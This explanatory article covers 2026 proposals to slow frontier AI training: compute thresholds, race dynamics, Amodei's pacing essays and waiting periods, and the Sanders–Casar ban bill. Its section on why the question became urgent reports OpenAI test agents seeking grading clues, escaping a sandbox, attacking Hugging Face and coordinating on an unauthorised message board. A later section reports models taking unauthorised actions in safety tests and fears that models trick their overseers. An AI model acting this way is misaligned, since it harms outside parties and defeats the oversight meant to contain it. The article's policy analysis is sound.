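# Proposals to slow frontier AI training: international approval, training bans and developer liability

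## How a frontier model is trained and where law could slow it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. During 2026, the heads of some of these companies, along with legislators, lawyers and researchers, argued that the companies should build these models more slowly, and several proposed laws to require it. The proposals range from a compulsory wait of two or three months between models to a permanent ban. Most apply to the training run, the continuous computation in which a developer uses data to adjust a model's internal numbers.

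### What a training run consumes

A language model uses internal numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct next token more probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the software adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to a good score more likely. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

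For years most gains in capability came from pre-training, but this has become less true, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Developers now also use computation for long reasoning when a model answers, for generating training data with other models, and for self-play, in which a model practises against itself. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of the computation. The study recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, with listed exceptions.

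A training run uses chips, electricity, data and money. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each drawing 700 watts, would draw about 138 megawatts at its peak. That figure includes the allowances for servers and cooling in *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Running the cluster for 90 days would take 216 million chip-hours and cost roughly $430 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, which it attributes to larger clusters, faster chips and longer runs.

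### Estimating the size of a run

The usual measure of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. There are two ways to estimate the total, and the first starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about four more. If the developer goes through the data several times, the total rises in proportion, and if only part of the model is active for each token, only that part counts. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for developers, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the worked examples, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

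The other estimate starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues once recommended assuming 30% for large language models, and Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The first formula gives the same total for a model with a trillion active parameters trained on about 52 trillion tokens.

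Legislators can attach legal duties to these numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The cluster in the example would pass that threshold in under three days. Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so a fixed threshold that covers only frontier models today will probably soon cover others too.

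Outsiders also struggle to estimate training compute accurately. When a developer has published its hardware, training time and utilisation, Epoch AI considers its own estimate accurate to within a factor of three. When Epoch relies on secondhand reports, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. An error of that size would place the example run anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Any authority that enforces a threshold therefore needs records from the developer or the company that rents out the chips.

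### Three points where law can act

The law can first intervene before the training run, when an authority can require a licence and refuse it if the developer cannot show that the run is safe enough. Training compute is a fairly good basis for this requirement, as Erben and colleagues argue, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and because it tracks cost, so the duty falls on the richest companies. But compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

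Law can also limit the chips and data available for a training run. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the example run would take 900 days. A state can reduce the supply of chips by restricting their manufacture, sale or export, without having to judge whether any particular model is dangerous. Limits on data, such as copyrighted books, have less predictable effects. The developer may train a smaller model, but it may also buy licences or generate substitute text and lose little time.

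The last point at which law could slow training comes after harm has occurred, when a court can make the developer pay damages. Because liability does not prohibit any training run, it slows training only if the developer itself calculates that further testing would cost less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined three measures in one proposal. In November 2026 he asked Congress for a power to block training and for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and he wanted companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules.

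People who favour these proposals may want different things. Slowing AI means letting capabilities grow at a lower rate, which Amodei calls pacing. A pause stops some kind of work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A ban has no end date. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the Texas congressman Greg Casar, who wants a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". In practice, a pause can be hard to tell from a ban, because a pause that lasts until someone proves safety may never end.

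Pausing one activity can also do very little to slow development overall. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while smaller-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it is slightly too low.

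### Why one developer hesitates to slow alone

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a more powerful model or hold back. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a similar arms race with invented numbers. A side gives up one unit to build, and if it builds alone, it takes the other side's ten units.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B +9 |
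| **A builds** | A +9, B −10 | A −1, B −1 |

A does better by building whatever B does, getting +9 rather than 0 if B doesn't build and −1 rather than −10 if B does. The same is true for B, so both build and end at −1, although both would have got 0 if neither had built. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) sees the AI race in these terms and argues that a company that slows while a rival does not "might suffer a permanent and decisive loss".

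There is some evidence that companies reason this way. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if the technology was coming anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was postponing its own training run.

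Grace does not think the table fits AI, because it leaves out the danger of AI itself. If *p* is the chance that building AI, whoever does it, destroys everything both sides have, then building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* and building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10*p*. Holding back is still worth 0 if the rival holds back and −10 if the rival builds. Grace works out the case where *p* = 50%. Building alone is then worth −1 and building together −6, so each side does best to copy the other. The same payoffs imply that each side builds whatever the other does if *p* is below 45%, and that neither builds if it is above 90%.

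The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how large each side believes the risk is. If A puts it at 50% and B at 10%, B builds regardless of what A does, and A builds too, though it would have preferred that nobody did, so one optimistic side is enough to start a race. The exact cut-offs apply only to this example, because Grace says the parameters are made up, but in general whether AI is a race depends on the payoffs, and those can change.

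A penalty is the most obvious way to change the payoffs. If the table assumes no risk of catastrophe, a fine of more than nine units makes holding back the better choice for anyone who faces it. At a 20% risk, a fine of seven is enough. The standard objection to a law in one country is that if only A faces the fine, A holds back and B gets +9.

Verification helps in the middle range, where each side wants to match the other and mainly needs to know what the other is doing. That is currently hard to find out. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the postponed training run or will see the new one.

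The leading developer can also slow down for as long as its lead lasts, but leads are short. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Export controls on chips are partly an attempt to lengthen the lead over China.

Two further arguments suggest that a cautious developer gives up less than the table implies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose the company with the better safety practice and tell its rivals why, and the rivals then adopt the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he gives no figures. Grace argues that one side's safety work also protects the other. In one of her models, a developer with a reckless rival does best to put everything into safety because half the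 benefit carries over to the rival's system, even though the developer's own chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. The result is sensitive to the inputs, and she claims little for the model.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. Anthropic's model Claude produces more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. That share does not measure how fast AI is advancing, and Amodei himself says that AI cannot yet build its successor without people. He worries that it may soon be able to, and that the process would then run faster than anyone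 could check the results.

The other reason was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity problems inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models were working as agents, acting on their own over many steps. MacCarthy and Beier recount that the agents looked online for answers and for clues to the grading, broke out of the sandbox and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part over six days and that some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

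Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's agents got into the environments of at least two outside parties besides Hugging Face. When Hugging Face was attacked, OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so what the public knows about the preceding weeks comes largely from the company's own report.

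The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gives no calculation for this. MacCarthy and Beier argue from the incident itself that a law that applies only from release comes too late, because the harm happened during development, before any release. It is less clear whether slower training is the remedy. They think better sandboxes might have contained these agents, but doubt that any sandbox would hold a sufficiently capable model. In its account of the incident, OpenAI mentioned "pacing capabilities when needed" as part of its response.

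### The 2023 pause letter and the change of mind

An earlier call to slow down came in 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei and Altman did not sign, according to The Indian Express. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and overlooked the ways AI was already being misused.

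Amodei objected for a different reason. He wrote in his September essay that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and studying them to understand the risks of later models would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show the faults that safety researchers want to understand. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on four things. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists them as operational discipline, alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing.

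In the November essay, Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Lifland disagrees with the third on timing, arguing that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research at once and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that the first reason counts against a pause by America alone, and would like Amodei to say whether he would still object to one that bound every relevant party.

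## Amodei's proposals: outside evaluators, power to block, and a waiting period

Dario Amodei published three essays on AI policy in 2026, each proposing stronger controls than the last. In June he wanted the US government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. By the end of November he also wanted the government to be able to stop a training run, and developers to wait two or three months before using a new model to build its successor. His plans rely on national law and coordination between governments, and do not include an international body to license training.

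### June: testing models like aircraft

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so stricter rules could easily have missed them. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work. Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which in his view proved that the risks had arrived.

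Amodei now compared AI models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified outside organisation test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could be a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect developers against political favouritism.

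Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, but the financial test would exclude smaller developers that cross it. Anthropic wants the government to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

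Developers above the threshold would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company. A developer might pick the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

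These rules would do little to slow training directly. The June essay proposes letting the government block deployment, but the developer would already have trained the model by then. A developer might still test more carefully during training to avoid being blocked later. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

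Internationally, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and adopt compatible safety rules. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". A few days earlier, Anthropic had gone further, writing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group, replied that a pause would need every government and AI firm to comply. It argued that each would have a strong incentive to defect and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a large state. This objection applies less to Amodei's testing rules, because one country can adopt them alone.

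### September: evaluators inside the companies

In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI. The first was for each frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

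Embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders check whether a company that says it has slowed down has really done so, though they cannot stop a training run. Amodei considers embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

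The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, points out that competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

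Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. The other two steps depended on other people, and Amodei had not yet said what limit on progress he wanted. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, and warned that policymakers might otherwise adopt a flawed version.

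### November: five principles for a law

Amodei gave a fuller answer twelve days later, proposing five principles that would apply only to frontier companies. The timing was favourable because Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders had joined calls for an AI bill.

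Developers would first have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. In the June proposal, the main check came before release. The assessment would cover the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

The second principle is compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the test subjects as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. According to a passage that Lifland quotes, the government could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

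This power is weaker than a training licence, which stops the developer from starting until an authority agrees. Amodei's rule lets the developer start after completing its own risk assessment, unless the government intervenes. If the agency is slow or short of staff, training goes ahead, and a 90-day run could finish before officials reach a decision.

Embedded evaluators, voluntary in September, become compulsory under the third principle. The fourth is the waiting period.

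The fifth principle is the closest to a licence. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the power in similar terms. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computation. He gives no values for them and suggests leaving that to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on evaluations.

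Before training, a capability threshold is harder to apply than a compute threshold because the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The agency would probably have to rely on these forecasts or have the developer test the model during training.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain subject to liability even if they comply with regulation. In the passage that thezvi quotes, companies would be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and courts would divide responsibility according to fault. This is a negligence standard, whereas strict liability would make even a careful developer pay. The June essay does not mention liability, and none of the three steps or five principles concerns copyright.

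### How the waiting period would slow research

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps researchers finish the next one sooner. Amodei would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to develop new models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Safety research would be exempt. He compares the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to ot.gr (2026). He expects people to use the time for more safety tests and better safeguards.

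The wait would slow research by less than its full length, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. As an illustration, suppose the new model would speed research up by a factor *s*, and the next goal needs *P* days of work at the old speed. Without a wait, the work takes *P*/*s* days. With a wait of *w* days, researchers do *w* days of work at the old speed and the remaining *P* − *w* at the new one, which takes *w* + (*P* − *w*)/*s* days in all. The difference is:

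delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If *s* is 1.5, a 75-day wait therefore delays research by 25 days, because researchers do in those 75 days what would have taken them 50 days with the new model. The following table gives the delay in days for other values.

| Length of wait | s = 1.2 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7 | 12.6 |
| 60 days | 10 | 20 | 30 | 54 |
| 75 days | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
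| 90 days | 15 | 30 | 45 | 81 |

The waiting period slows research only a little while new models are slightly better research assistants than old ones, but slows it much more once they do most of the work. A restraint on AI development should tighten in this way as models speed up research. However, each wait can delay progress by no more than its own length.

The formula treats *s* as the speed-up of all research, including the parts that the model cannot help with. If a model doubles the speed of programming but researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, *s* is only 1.33, and a 75-day wait sets the company back 19 days. The formula also assumes that the company would otherwise use the new model at full effect from the first day. A company that would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway loses nothing from those two weeks. Finally, the formula assumes that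 researchers cannot make up the time afterwards, for example by saving chip time during the wait and then running a backlog of experiments.

Nobody outside the companies has a good measurement of *s*, but there is some evidence. Freedom Bunker reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Several models contributed to that increase. If three contributed equally, each sped up research by a factor of about 1.2, and a 75-day wait would have delayed research by about 13 days per model.

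Lifland used a more detailed forecasting model, in which AI's contribution to research grows over time. He assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. In the forecast, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It delayed AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which is longer than a single waiting period, presumably because delays to successive models add up. Both figures are highly uncertain. Lifland supports the waiting period but would like a longer one.

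Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, also thinks the waits are too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes his objection that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The arithmetic partly supports him. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, a 90-day rule allows about four such steps a year and a 60-day rule about six. Development could accelerate up to that limit, and each step could also be bigger than the one before. Amodei would have to reply that the agency can lengthen the wait and can block models under the fifth principle. Those powers would only work if the agency used them early, since it would have less time to decide as research sped up.

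A law would also have to define which models must wait and what they are compared with. A developer could avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement across many models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. If a model has to wait only when it is better than every other company's, the leader waits while a rival a month behind can put a slightly weaker model to work immediately. Comparing each model with the same company's previous one would treat companies more equally, but weaker developers would then have to wait too.

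American law would not make Chinese developers wait. At 25 days per model, about seven waits would use up a six-month lead if nothing else changed. Amodei wants to slow China through tighter export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. According to thezvi, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. If the bills worked, American companies would lose less of their lead during each wait.

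### Anthropic's 14-day version and its delayed training run

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period. In Lifland's model, keeping the 14-day wait until AI research is fully automated delays full automation by a median of about two weeks, and delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

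In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is an upper limit, because he assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no research gets done during the waits. With *s* at 1.5, the same six waits gain 28 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

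The postponed training run is a separate measure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and to secure its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it beyond January if necessary. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial", given how short the leads between American companies are.

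Lifland's estimate of two to three days is far smaller because the two men measure different things. A company that starts its next large run six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the industry as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

Anthropic's changes may have improved its security more than they slowed its work. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up heavily restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, according to Diario TI. Dozens of technical staff moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the company plans to move more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei presents all of these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can still end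 them.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. The blogger still believes there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But only Anthropic can say when its security is good enough for training to begin, and under the 14-day rule it also decides what counts as safety research. The embedded evaluators could help here if the company lets them see how its researchers use each new model.

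### Rival plans from OpenAI and Hassabis

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for limiting superintelligence. It relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, according to Diario TI. Agreeing on standards might be quicker than passing a law. But a company could leave when the agreement became costly, and the antitrust problem would remain unless the government gave its approval.

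OpenAI also proposed perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Amodei welcomed the proposal as a step towards a common measure of capability, which any agreed limit would need. However, perplexity does not measure how dangerous a model is, and a company might make a model better at acting as an agent without changing its perplexity much.

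Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on wider questions of AI governance, favours a body to set industry standards. Ramos describes it as a partnership between government and companies, and fears the companies would have too much influence over its funding and organisation. Altman and Brockman would leave the limits to the companies, while Hassabis would have companies and government set them together. Amodei now wants a public agency to set them, with legal power to enforce them.

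### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

An agency that can block training still has to decide when to do so. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

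Tests can reveal a danger much more easily than they can rule one out. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker, and one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. Behaviour that appears in one run out of twelve is easy to find. But if a model does something catastrophic once in 1,000 runs, there is about an 89% chance that 122 runs would show nothing, while a company that used the model a million times could expect about 1,000 catastrophes. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but some employees of AI companies fear that their newest models are learning to trick the people who oversee them.

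The effect of this uncertainty depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous before it can block training, dangerous models will sometimes get through. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe comes close to a ban, since few models may ever pass. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" does not specify how much evidence the agency would need.

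Lifland, who belongs to the same group as Westover and Sheffield, still thinks the government should have the power to block. He expects disputed decisions under any procedure because so little is known about assessing these risks, but he prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's danger against their own profits. This is a good argument for the power, though it does not show that officials would use it well. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. That is not quite fair, since Amodei asked for protection against favouritism in June and for a defined procedure in November, though he has left the details to others.

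The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computation companies use for AI research, though officials would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved to hold progress to the same pace. The limit applies whether or not anyone can show that a particular model is dangerous. The waiting period has a similar advantage over testing, because a model has to wait even if it passes every test. Westover and Sheffield's objection therefore applies mostly to the power to block and the capability thresholds.

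Companies can more easily manipulate risk assessments they do themselves. thezvi supports making these assessments compulsory and having outsiders audit them, but he doubts a law could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points to Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's transparency law, SB 53, and keeps a separate policy that actually guides its decisions.

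### Who oversees the companies, and what Anthropic lobbies for

Ramos welcomed the September plan as a call for more time but objected to companies overseeing themselves. She argues that businesses that profit from a product should not be the only ones to judge its risks, and asks who would choose the embedded evaluators. She would prefer the government to call for a slowdown and use the time to build an independent regulator. The United States has little such oversight. Under an order President Trump signed in June, companies can volunteer to let the government examine a new model for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. Ramos thinks even this short review would take far more expertise than the public sector now has.

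The November principles meet much of her objection, since they would make outside evaluators compulsory and let an agency overrule the company. Access is still a problem. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Freedom Bunker reports that when METR published its November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure that matters most for setting the length of a waiting period. A law could give evaluators a right to see such evidence and pass it to the agency in confidence.

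Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was a draft that the industry produced in October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block only models that threatened imminent catastrophic harm.

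That standard is far narrower than the "unacceptable risk" standard in Amodei's essay. A model still in training will rarely threaten imminent harm, so under the October draft the government could probably almost never have stopped a training run. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June framework, which would have let Congress displace state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

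Bullock believes that people at Anthropic now regard the draft as a mistake, but he does not find that explanation plausible. He says everything in the company's lobbying record suggests that it wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. The record is more mixed, since Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, though Amodei was ambivalent in 2024 about SB 1047, a stricter California bill. But transparency laws do not let a state stop a training run, so Anthropic's support for them is little evidence of whether it would accept a law that did.

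Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his five principles as possible "one of my top priorities". To find out whether he means it, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

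## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that outperforms people at most mental work. It would also stop developers from training other large models until a new federal department has written safety rules. Amodei would instead let a government agency decide case by case which models are too dangerous to train.

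### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The idea of banning superintelligence until certain conditions are met comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Sanders cited the Statement in a bill published in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress protected the public from AI.

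The September bill goes further than the Statement because it sets no conditions for lifting its ban on superintelligence, which would last until Congress repealed it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's pause on other large models would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

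Neither condition has a set date. The department would be part of the cabinet, so the president would nominate its head and the Senate would vote on the nominee. A president who opposed the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules, while one who supported it could leave posts empty. If "fully staffed" means every post is filled, the pause could continue for years after the rules are written, because large departments nearly always have vacancies.

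After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The charter resembles a training licence but covers the company rather than a single training run. How much the department could slow each run would depend on whether its rules let it reject a plan.

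Individuals who violate the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. In a race like the one in Grace's example, dissolution would outweigh almost anything a company could gain by building superintelligence, but only if the company expected to be caught and convicted.

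The pause would apply in the United States whether or not other countries agreed to one. The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, and to use export controls and cooperation with allies for the same purpose. The new department and the State Department would work on the agreements together.

### One training run under the Act

The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ over its 90-day run. If the developer started this run during the pause, it would break the law on the third day, when the total reached 10²⁵, regardless of the model's abilities. A prosecutor would need only records of how many chips ran and for how long.

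The case is less clear if the developer does a little more training on a model it finished before the pause. If the count includes the earlier training, the extra training is illegal from the first operation. If each round counts separately, the developer can use the whole cluster for nearly three days on each round.

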